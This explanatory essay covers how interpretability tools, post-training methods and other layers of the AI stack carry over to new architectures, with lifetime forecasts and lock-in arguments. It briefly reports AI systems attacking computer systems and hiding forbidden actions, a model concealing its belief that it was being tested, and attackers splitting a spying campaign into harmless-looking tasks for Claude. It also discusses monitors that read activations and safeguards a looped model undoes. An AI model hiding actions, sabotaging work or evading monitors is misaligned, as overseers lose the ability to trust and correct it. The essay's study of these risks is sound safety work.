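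Hybrids are now more important commercially than pure Mamba models, but they are harder to judge from these results. Paulo and colleagues left out an early hybrid, StripedHyena, because its attention blocks put it outside their definition of a recurrent network. Probes and steering should work on hybrids, since they work on both designs that hybrids combine. Attention-head analysis would cover only the layers that use full attention.

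### Sparse autoencoders on diffusion models

Diffusion models produce text differently, so tools designed for left-to-right models need more adaptation. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA, and on two left-to-right models of similar size, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.

They had to make two new choices. During training, some of a diffusion model's tokens are hidden, so the researchers trained one autoencoder on the hidden positions and another on the visible ones. They also had to decide when to steer, because a diffusion model goes over the whole answer many times. They added the chosen feature at each of 30 passes. The steering score in this table rises when the intended concept appears more strongly in the text and falls when the text becomes less fluent:

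| Layer | Qwen 2.5 7B | Dream 7B, better of two autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 |

Dream was easier to steer at five of the six layers. The comparison somewhat favours Dream, because two autoencoders were available for it and the steering was applied at every position in every pass. Dream's developers also started from Qwen's weights, so its success is weak evidence about diffusion models trained from scratch. LLaDA was trained from scratch, however, and its autoencoders were also usable.

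Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how much the model's error rises when the autoencoder's copy replaces the real activations. In the early layers of both diffusion models, the error sometimes fell, so in these models a good result on this check does not prove that the copy is faithful. In Dream, the features at a position also kept changing after the model had chosen a token there. A monitor that read each token's activations only when the model chose it could miss these later changes.

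### Looped models

A looped model runs the same blocks several times, which can make a tool lose data without raising an error. Tools that record activations usually attach to a block and save its output. If the block runs four times, each output overwrites the previous one, and the researcher sees only the fourth.

Early results on looped models were discouraging. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied Huginn, the looped research model with 3.5 billion weights, running its four shared blocks 16 times on small sums such as (9 + 8) × 2. The study used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate activations. The lens mostly showed numbers after the first three shared blocks, but words such as "friendships" and "impulse" after the fourth. Passing the fourth block's activations through Huginn's two closing blocks before the output layer gave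 digits instead. But for the first block, this second method gave words like "clarification", where the logit lens had found numbers.

Lu and colleagues also checked whether intermediate results appeared before final ones, which would suggest step-by-step reasoning. They found little evidence of this but noted that their tools might have missed some, and a later tool did detect more.

That tool is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced at Anthropic to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. The lens measures how a small change in the activations at an early layer, h<sub>early</sub>, affects those at a later one, h<sub>late</sub>, and averages over many texts:

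J = average of ∂h<sub>late</sub>/∂h<sub>early</sub>.

Multiplying early activations by J converts them into a form the output layer can decode. In ordinary Transformers, the middle layers contain concepts the model can report and use flexibly. Gurnee and colleagues call these concepts a global workspace, after a theory of how the brain shares information.

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) adapted the lens by treating every run of a block as a separate layer. Counted this way, Huginn has 68 layers, and Ouro, which runs its 48 blocks four times, has 192. They first aimed the lens at Ouro's final layer, but it showed only punctuation in the first three loops. They got meaningful concepts once they fitted a separate lens for the end of each loop.

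They traced the reason with a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". Italy isn't named, but the model has to think of it. They checked that the concept was present at both ends of each route, then tested whether the lens could carry it from one end to the other:

| Route | Layers apart | Similarity of the whole state | Does "Italy" arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, within the stack | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
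| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, from one loop to the next | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

Overall similarity was higher between Ouro's loops than in Qwen, yet the concept was lost. Ouro's developers trained it to be able to produce a token at the end of every loop, so it converts its conclusions into something close to words at each loop's end, and the next loop rebuilds the concept in its own form. Huginn was not trained this way, and its lenses worked over about two repeats.

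This affects any safeguard that works by changing activations. If a developer removed a dangerous concept from one of Ouro's loops, the next loop would tend to reconstruct it, so the developer would have to remove it from all the remaining loops too. In Huginn, a change near the end is enough. When the researchers inserted a concept from outside and asked the model to report it, Ouro could do so, but Huginn failed all 97 times. Huginn could almost always put concepts it had computed itself into words.

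The method carried over to both looped models, but it had to be applied differently to each. The work on Huginn also shows why a negative result on a new architecture is hard to interpret. The model may lack what the tool is designed to detect, or it may have it in a form or place that the tool doesn't cover.

### What has to be rebuilt for each model

A method can transfer fully to the next model even though a tool trained on the old model is useless there. A probe for Claude Opus 4 is a list of weights, one for each number in a row of that model's activations, and in the next model the same positions represent something else, even if both models are ordinary Transformers. Researchers therefore lose some tools each time a model is retired, and if the architecture changes, they also have to find out where to apply the new ones.

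The cost of adapting a method to a new architecture varies widely. Wang and Reid fitted their lenses on 1,000 short passages using one to three B200 chips. Fitting the main lens took about three hours for Qwen3.6, which has 27 billion weights, and fitting the full set for Ouro took under three. At an assumed $5 an hour per chip, even three chips running for three hours would cost $45. In Huginn, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly, lenses fitted to different repeats were nearly identical, so one could serve for all of them.

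A set of sparse autoencoders can have more weights than the model it explains. Wang, Ge and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each of the 12 layers of Pythia, a Transformer with 160 million weights. Each autoencoder has a dictionary of 24,576 features, with 768 encoder weights and 768 decoder weights per feature, or about 38 million weights in all. Together, the 12 autoencoders have about 450 million weights, nearly three times as many as Pythia.

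Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders to describe a model's activations in words. One model turns an activation into a short text, and another tries to recover the activation from that text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start both as copies of the model they want to study and train them with reinforcement learning. For a leading model, that means training two more models of about its size. The results can justify the expense, as when checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 used these tools and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

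An interpretability tool sometimes still works after further training of the same model. Wang, Jiang and colleagues applied autoencoders trained on the basic version of Dream to the version trained to follow instructions. The reused autoencoders worked almost as well as new ones at five of the six layers tested, but much worse at the deepest. Reusing them would save a developer work during post-training, except in the layers closest to the model's output, which post-training is most likely to change.

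Researchers could avoid most of this expense by studying a model's own neurons. In a Transformer, these are the units in the second half of each block, and they exist as soon as the model does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used these neurons to steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This approach suits rapid turnover among Transformers, but it is less suitable when the new architecture is one like Mamba, which has hardly any equivalent of these neurons.

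New designs can also make networks easier to interpret, as Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model, almost no neurons had an obvious meaning. With later improvements in architecture, and no change in size or training data, at least 99 percent did. Cammarata presents the broader claim, that networks in general are legible, as a working hypothesis. But the image result suggests that engineers who improve a network for other reasons can also make it easier to interpret.

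### Whether different networks learn the same features

Rebuilding a tool would be easier if different networks represented the world in similar ways, because researchers could match a new model's features with ones they had already studied. Such similarity is plausible because networks trained on the same world have to capture the same facts, and some ways of organising those facts may work better than others.

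Wang, Ge and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia and a Mamba model of similar size. They ran a million tokens through both and recorded how strongly each autoencoder feature responded to each token. They then matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose responses correlated most closely with its own, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. They needed a baseline for these correlations because even two autoencoders trained on the same network don't learn identical features.

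| Pythia features matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second autoencoder on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 compared with changing the random start. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature halfway up Pythia usually had its match about halfway up Mamba.

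The correlations were weaker for complicated ideas. The features with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix, and any network that reads the same tokens will probably learn those. Features for broader themes often scored between 0.3 and 0.8. A deception feature, which would matter far more for safety than a punctuation feature, is likely to be in this more complicated group. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models. Both models had also trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning about the same world from the effect of training on the same text.

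Evidence from text embeddings is stronger in one respect, because it covers models with different training data. In 2025, researchers at Cornell University introduced vec2vec, which translates one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text in both. The task is like matching two maps of the same cities when neither has names and one is rotated. The pattern of distances is often enough to work out which dot is which. Vec2vec trains its translators to produce output that resembles the second model's real embeddings, to preserve the distances between texts, and to recover the original embedding when the output is translated back. For the best pairs of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with the true embeddings, where 1 means the same direction.

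If such translation became reliable, customers would no longer have to process a whole collection again when they changed embedding models. The result is more limited as evidence for safety. Developers train embedding models specifically to place texts with similar meanings close together, so these models are more likely to have matching representations than the middle layers of chatbots are. Shared representations would make a new system easier to interpret, but people would still have to check how it uses them, because two networks could represent honesty in the same way while only one of them acted honestly.

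### Post-training from human feedback to verifiable rewards

Alignment training depends less on a network's internal structure than interpretability does. Its methods have changed several times since 2017, mostly while the Transformer stayed in place:

| Method | Introduced | Who or what scores the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback with PPO | 2017–2022 | A reward model trained on people's choices |
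| AI feedback | 2022 | A reward model trained partly on an AI's choices |
| Direct preference optimisation | 2023 | Nobody during training; it uses stored choices |
| Verifiable rewards | 2024 | A program that checks the answer |

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used the original method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They showed people pairs of short clips of the robot and asked which looked better, and the robot learned from about 900 such choices. OpenAI later applied the method to language models and used it for InstructGPT in 2022. People compared answers, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trained the language model to score well. PPO limits how much each update can gain by changing an answer's probability, which helps keep training stable. It is cumbersome because the developer typically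 has to run four networks: the model in training, a frozen copy of it, the reward model and one that estimates future rewards.

In late 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI method replaced part of the human labour in alignment training. A model criticised and revised its own answers according to written principles, and an AI compared pairs of answers for harmlessness. The rest of the procedure stayed much the same.

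Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Stanford researchers in 2023, kept the human choices and removed the reward model. It takes the formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β, and turns it around to express the reward through an answer's probability before training, p<sub>0</sub>, and after it, p:

r(y) = β ln[p(y)/p<sub>0</sub>(y)] + a constant.

In the usual model of human choice, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>), where r is an answer's reward. The reward is β times the log of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability, plus a constant. The constant is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels, and the developer can adjust the language model directly until it predicts the recorded choices. Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability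 of A and halved that of B. The difference in reward is ln 2 − ln 0.5, or 1.39, which predicts that people prefer A 80 percent of the time. If they chose A every time, further training raises the probability of A relative to B.

Verifiable rewards became prominent with reasoning models. A program checks whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests, so training doesn't have to rely on predictions of what people would prefer. DeepSeek trained R1 this way with a simpler relative of PPO. The model tries each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer is 0.75 above it and a wrong one is 0.25 below.

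Each change to alignment methods replaced one or two parts and kept the others. Developers still begin with a pretrained model, compare alternative answers and make the better ones more likely. They still need preferences from people or AI for qualities that no program can fully check, such as honesty and tact. But some developers now leave out the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

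The newer formulas can depend on the architecture in ways the older idea did not. DPO needs the probability of a whole answer, which is easy to calculate for an ordinary model by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens in order. A diffusion model has no fixed order, so developers have to estimate the probability by repeatedly hiding different parts of the answer, and the estimate adds noise to training. A looped Transformer that generates one token at a time doesn't need this estimate.

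### Anthropic's change of priorities

Interpretability researchers at the leading laboratories have also been changing what they work on. Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by dividing them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had moved over the past year towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

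Models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so monitors need to read activations as well as text. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it did so, and Lindsey's team now spends much of its time on such cases. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text works well enough that Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on it. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

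Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither team gave portability as its main reason, but the change probably makes their methods more portable. A full wiring diagram of one Transformer would lose much of its value when the architecture changed, while a procedure for turning activations into words can be repeated on the next model. The disadvantage is that the laboratory has to redo the work for each new model, and researchers may learn less about why the procedure works or when it will fail.

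### Systems that are not language models

All of these experiments involve networks that learn from large amounts of text. The first AI systems able to escape human control might differ from these networks more than the networks differ from each other. For example, they might gain most of their skills from a growing memory, or learn to pursue goals before they learn much about the world.

Some alignment researchers expect much of today's work to carry over to new architectures. Tests for dangerous abilities don't require access to a model's internals, and researchers could repeat many training experiments on any system that learns. For instance, they could train a new system in the same environments they used for language models to find out whether cheating on one task leads to wider misconduct. These alignment researchers also expect sparse features to reappear, because any one task uses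 only a small part of a capable system's knowledge.

Another argument for aligning today's language models doesn't require any method to transfer to new architectures. People will probably use these models to build, test and supervise whatever replaces them. Trustworthy models would make the new systems safer, while untrustworthy ones could sabotage the work. This argument seems right, but the same models would also help people build the new systems faster, perhaps before anyone knew how to control them.

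*Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) gives three reasons for doubt. A new architecture could leave researchers starting from scratch, developers can skip alignment training or undo it, and safe components can form an unsafe whole. The essay cites a spying campaign in which attackers divided their work into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to Claude one at a time, without revealing the purpose. But it also suggests that an aligned AI coordinating such tasks might refuse, because a coordinator needs to see the larger plan.

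A test could also run perfectly on a new kind of system while its results mean something different. Questions that reliably identify which language models flatter might not predict how another kind of system behaves, because its answers and behaviour may not come from the same source. Even some current models refuse a harmful request in chat but carry it out when they have tools. The gap between answers and behaviour could be much wider in a system that had never learned from human writing. The Mamba and diffusion experiments can't rule this out because both kinds of model learned from such writing.

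The alignment researcher John Wentworth advises people to look for principles that will carry over to the next paradigm. Wentworth would work on the hardest parts of the problem first and leave the easier ones for later. It is hard to tell which ideas will carry over. So far, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations has worked in Transformers, Mamba, diffusion models and looped models. The idea that long reasoning has to appear as text depends on the depth of the network and already looks fragile.

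Researchers can already look for ideas that might fail on a new architecture. Mamba, Dream, Huginn and Ouro are all free to download, and fitting a lens takes hours. A team with a new safeguard could try it on one of these models before a laboratory depends on it. A failure would show what the safeguard had been relying on, though a success would not guarantee that it will work on an unknown future system.

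## How the layers compare, and the case for and against lock-in in the slow ones

The layer a safeguard relies on determines how soon the safeguard has to work on something new. The table lists the main facts about each layer, with ages as of December 2026.

| Layer | Age | Last replacement | Cost of leaving | Who could change it | Partial displacement so far | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
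| Models and scaffolds | Mostly under 3 years | Every few months | Usually low | Each developer | Complete, many times over | Tests and protections go out of date |
| CUDA | 19 years | None | High for small buyers, bearable for the largest | Nvidia; big buyers can leave | Other designers shipped about a third of new AI computing power in late 2025 | Gives governments a point of control; puts unusual networks at a disadvantage |
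| PyTorch | 9 years | Overtook TensorFlow in research in 2019 | Low for a new project, high for a running product | Its developers; any laboratory for itself | Google trains Gemini with JAX | Makes networks easy to inspect; spreads security faults |
| Common Crawl | 19 years | None, though the corpora made from it change often | Nobody can collect vanished pages again | Publishers, by blocking; developers, by filtering | Licensed articles, synthetic text, companies' own crawlers | Allows shared filters; spreads poisoned pages |
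| BPE tokenizers | 10 years | None for the method; Anthropic changed its vocabulary in April 2026 | Low for a new model | Each laboratory | Byte models, still small | Glitch tokens, mostly repairable |
| Next-token prediction | 8 years | None at OpenAI or Anthropic | Loss of tuning and forecasts | Each laboratory | More reinforcement learning; some diffusion models | Teaches human concepts before rewards |
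| Transformer | 9 years | None since it displaced recurrent networks | Loss of tuning | Each laboratory | Hybrids with little attention; looped models | Long reasoning has to appear as text |
| Chat roles | 4 years | None; OpenAI changed its markup in August 2025 | Low for the markup, higher for the roles | Laboratories and their customers together | New developer and tool roles | Ranks instructions without separating them from data |

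These layers last for different reasons. CUDA and PyTorch are platforms, and they last because a lot of other people's code has to keep running on them. Common Crawl is mainly a stock of old pages, and those that have disappeared from the web can't be collected again at any price. Tokenizers, next-token prediction and the Transformer are design choices that a laboratory can change for its next model without asking anyone, so by the economic definition they aren't locked in, even after eight to ten years. The chat roles are half as old but probably harder to abandon, because they are a convention between developers and their customers.

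Companies also get the chance to change some layers more often than others. A company can reconsider its chips with each large order, but it normally reconsiders its tokenizer only when it pretrains a new model, which can happen less often than it releases one. OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the pretrained GPT-4o, and all of them kept its vocabulary. A company may never review the framework inside a working product.

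### Estimating how long a layer has left

If you know nothing about a thing except its age, a, there is a simple estimate of its future. The chance that it lasts at least t more years is

a/(a + t).

The Transformer is nine years old. Its chance of lasting nine more years is 9/18, or one half. Its chance of lasting three more is 9/12, which leaves a one-in-four chance that something replaces it within three years.

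The rule follows from an argument by the astrophysicist Richard Gott. If you come across a thing at a random moment of its life, the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A thing of age a will last more than t further years only if that fraction is below a/(a + t), which has probability a/(a + t). Ord (2023) works through the mathematics in *The Lindy Effect* and reports that Gott tried the method on the 44 plays running on Broadway when he published the argument. All 42 that had closed by 2016 fell within the predicted range. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the range for remaining life runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age. For the Transformer, the range is 12 weeks to 351 years.

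Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that Gott's reasoning gives no forecast for a thing whose age you already know. Ord uses human lifespans to show what can go wrong. Suppose you guess, once in every year of a person's life, that they have as long left as they have already lived. Across a population, half your guesses will be too high and half too low, as the rule implies. But you will also have predicted five more years for every five-year-old and ninety more for every ninety-year-old.

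Ord also derives the formula in a second way that matters more for lock-in. This derivation assumes that a layer faces a constant but unknown yearly risk of replacement, and that every value from zero up to some maximum is equally likely. Each year the layer survives makes the high values less plausible, so the forecast of its remaining life gets longer even though the layer hasn't changed. A longer forecast is therefore not evidence that the layer is becoming harder to leave.

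### Scott Alexander's forecast

The writer Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post from May 2026. The post answers people who think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that it needs one. Language models and the Transformer arrived nine years before the post, so under the rule an equally large advance has a 25 percent chance of arriving within three years. An advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, has the same chance of arriving within about five years.

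The formula's main weakness here is that it has no term for AI speeding up research. Alexander does mention this, in a parenthesis, and treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait. How far below the bound the answer lies depends on how the risk of replacement grows. Extending Ord's derivation gives these figures for the Transformer:

| Yearly risk of replacement | One-in-four chance within | Even chance within |
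|---|---|---|
| Constant but unknown | 3 years | 9 years |
| Grows in proportion to the Transformer's age | 1.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Doubles every three years | 1.1 years | 2.7 years |

The three-year doubling time is invented, but Ord shows that any exponential growth in the risk eventually removes the advantage of age. With this doubling time, CUDA's median remaining lifetime falls from 19 years to three. Faster research needn't raise the risk this much, though, because AI also improves existing designs. For example, AlphaEvolve found a faster kernel that made it cheaper to keep training Gemini in the usual way.

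People also know far more about these layers than how old they are. In a companion post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander recommends the rule for "true ignorance" and prefers a model of the process when one is available. At the start of 2017, Theano was about nine years old, so the rule gave it a 90 percent chance of lasting another year. That September, Mila announced that it would stop developing Theano. Anyone who had noticed how much Google was spending on TensorFlow would have given Theano worse odds, though one failed forecast at 90 percent doesn't refute the rule.

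Alexander's own account of how paradigms change doesn't fit the formula well either. He says that the leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better, but will try the available alternatives within a few months if progress stalls. If he is right, the risk of replacement would stay low for years and then jump. The results of the next few large training runs would be better evidence about the Transformer's future than its age is.

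### Why slow layers could fix what matters for safety

The best argument for looking at the slow layers starts from the fact that a safer kind of network can lose to other designs just because it costs more to try. Chips, frameworks and years of tuning determine which designs are cheap.

Seol (2026) argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that GPUs made the Transformer the easy choice and that researchers then read too much into its success. One image model cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares and processes them as a sequence, much like words. An audio model does the same with a picture of sound frequencies. Seol thinks each kind of data needs a network structured for it. The Transformer's efficiency on GPUs doesn't show that those other networks would have been better, but it could explain why few people tested them.

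When many developers use the same archive or library, a fault in it affects all of them and can carry over into their next models.

The argument also requires that no single actor can move the layer. Jedlička, following the political scientist Paul Pierson, says that lock-in often comes less from technical superiority than from coordination, money already spent, organisational routines and even small accidents. A company that dislikes the result can't undo any of this alone. If so, work on a slow layer matters more than work on the latest model because its effects last longer, and it should be done early, before other people build on the layer.

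CUDA comes closest to meeting all three conditions. It makes some networks much cheaper than others, most laboratories use it, and a university can't afford to leave it. Next-token prediction and the Transformer probably influence a model's behaviour more than CUDA does, but any large laboratory could drop either. So the layers that most influence a model's behaviour are mostly not the hardest to leave.

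### Merit and past displacement

The simplest objection to the lock-in explanation is that these layers have lasted because they work. Google designs its own chips and wrote its own frameworks, so neither CUDA nor PyTorch forced it to keep building Transformers, yet it does. This evidence is imperfect, because TPUs are also built for matrix multiplication and Google benefits from the same published research as everyone else. Still, MiniMax tried a design with much less full attention and went back, which is hard to explain by switching costs alone.

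If layers stay fixed because they are better than the alternatives, "lock-in" is the wrong word for much of the stack. But "better" here usually means better results for the same computation, because companies pay for computation. Byte models do worse on that measure, which also doesn't include how easy a network is to inspect. A layer can therefore be the best choice for every laboratory that uses it but a poor one for the people who have to oversee the models. Persuading laboratories to replace such a layer would still be difficult, because of profit rather than the cost of switching.

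A stronger objection is that slow layers have been displaced before. OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their vocabularies, and several developers have removed full attention from most of their models' blocks. A claim at the start of 2018 that TensorFlow was locked in would have proved wrong within two years.

In most of these cases, though, the neighbouring layers did not change. Researchers who moved to PyTorch kept Python and Nvidia's libraries, and Anthropic's customers still sent ordinary text. A design that needs several layers to change at once is much harder to adopt, and existing layers may block it even if developers can replace each one separately. Capsule networks, for example, suited neither the chips nor the frameworks, and fixing one problem would have left the other.

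As a remedy, Seol proposes joining different kinds of network through standardised interfaces, so that engineers could choose the right structure for each task. This has a similar difficulty, because the interfaces would themselves become a slow layer if many developers adopted them.

### Protections that could disappear

Several of the slow layers help with safety, and the danger is that these will change too easily. Astra shows how quickly readable reasoning can weaken. A laboratory that gives up this kind of protection, or a chip buyer that moves out of reach of export controls, gets the benefit while other people bear much of the risk.

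This objection weakens the general argument most, because it reverses the advice. Someone worried about lock-in would try to keep options open, but someone worried about losing readable reasoning would want laboratories to commit to it and would be glad if it became hard to abandon.

Freezing a whole layer would be a clumsy way to keep models' reasoning readable. A rule that required today's Transformer would also preserve its single stream of tokens, which makes prompt injection hard to prevent. A limit on how much a model can do without readable reasoning would leave engineers free to change the design.

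### Laws, firms and dependence on deployed systems

Ownership of AI computing power may be harder to change than any technical choice. Five companies own most of it worldwide, and they would still own it if they all replaced Nvidia's chips with their own.

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, describe several kinds of lock-in. Data centres and supply chains are expensive and last a long time, so companies keep using them. Rules can also cause lock-in. If a regulator looks only at the electricity and water that AI uses directly, companies have little reason to develop a fundamentally different kind of system. Companies in a concentrated market can then influence the next set of rules. The paper's example is the EU's AI Act, whose final negotiations weakened environmental provisions that the European Parliament had proposed. The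 paper is about environmental harm, but the same companies also lobby on safety.

A customer's dependence on one supplier can weaken safety more directly. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) argues that switching costs remove much of the market pressure on AI suppliers to reduce risks. In an invented example, a hospital finds a fault in its AI system that will cost it $3 million over the rest of its contract. If changing suppliers costs $1 million, the hospital will leave, so the supplier has a good reason to fix the fault. If changing costs $5 million, the hospital will stay and complain. Monitoring found the fault in both cases, but the supplier risks losing the customer only in the first.

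Customers can switch models quickly when a program only sends text and reads the answer, but *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* describes a deeper dependence, which it calls software production lock-in. A company that has AI agents write its software may fit its tests, internal knowledge and working methods to one supplier's platform. It could then use a new model every few months and still be unable to leave the supplier. The lock-in would then be in the scaffold, one of the fastest-changing layers, so someone looking for lock-in in old technology would miss it.

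Laws can also make a technical layer harder to change. OpenAI's proposed limits rely partly on perplexity, which can't be used to compare diffusion models directly with other models. A rule based only on perplexity would either exclude diffusion models or discourage laboratories from building them. A threshold based on arithmetic operations, like California's, applies to any kind of network.

The technical choices still matter alongside the outside ones. Market share doesn't explain why a model can solve a problem without writing down its reasoning. And sometimes only institutions can change a slow layer, as with Britain's coal wagons.

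### Whether AI makes switching harder or easier

AI systems now write much of the code that the lower layers depend on, so they could change how hard those layers are to leave. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, tested whether AI favours technologies that are already popular. They gave five models 3,011 programming problems and asked for solutions in nine languages, more than 135,000 in all. These are the shares that passed at the first attempt for four of the models:

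| Model | Python | Rust | Erlang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Turbo | 37.0% | 2.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.0% | 24.1% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.9% | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8% | 71.2% | 24.3% |

In rare languages such as Erlang, most of the failed programs didn't compile, which suggests the models had seen too little of the language to learn its grammar. Gu and colleagues also had coding assistants build 17 applications with six combinations of frameworks. The assistants usually finished within three attempts when the frameworks were popular. With less common frameworks, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked.

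The worry is a feedback loop in which programmers choose the tools that AI handles well, write more code with them, and so supply more training text for the next models. In Arthur's model, each earlier adopter would then add more to a tool's value for the next one, and a smaller lead would be enough to take the market. Gu and colleagues measured the gap in performance but not the loop, and they acknowledge they can't separate AI's contribution from the advantages popular languages already had. The gap also varies between models. Rust was nearly unusable with the weakest model but came within nine points of Python with the strongest, and later models program much better than any of these.

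In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026), Mabrok makes a related argument about research. If scientists mostly use AI to get faster results from existing methods, those methods become more productive, and scientists lose more by abandoning them. This could easily happen in AI research, where an agent can tune a Transformer overnight but has few examples to learn from when the design is new.

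Mabrok also gives the opposing case. An AI system has no career or doctorate tied to the old method, and its training text covers abandoned alternatives as well as successful ones, so it could connect a forgotten method to a current problem. That is plausible, but a system with no career to protect may still pick up habits from its training text. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which models chose Python for 58 percent of tasks where speed was critical, even though a language like Rust may have suited those tasks better.

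The stronger reason to expect easier switching is that AI can do the tedious work involved. AI-written kernels are the clearest case so far. In the earlier invented example, a buyer needed 40,000 chips to recover the cost of a port. If AI cut that cost by 90 percent, 4,000 chips would be enough, and porting would make sense for many more companies. A university with 500 chips would still lose money unless the cost fell by almost 99 percent or somebody else published the port.

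Such savings depend on having something to copy and a way to check the result, so CUDA code and framework code should become easier to leave first. AI can't recover a web page that nobody saved or make thousands of separate companies adopt a new message format on the same day. It may also help less with a completely new kind of network than with a move between existing chips, because a new network has no older version to check it against. Easier switching could therefore weaken export controls well before it allows a fair test of a network that is easy to inspect.
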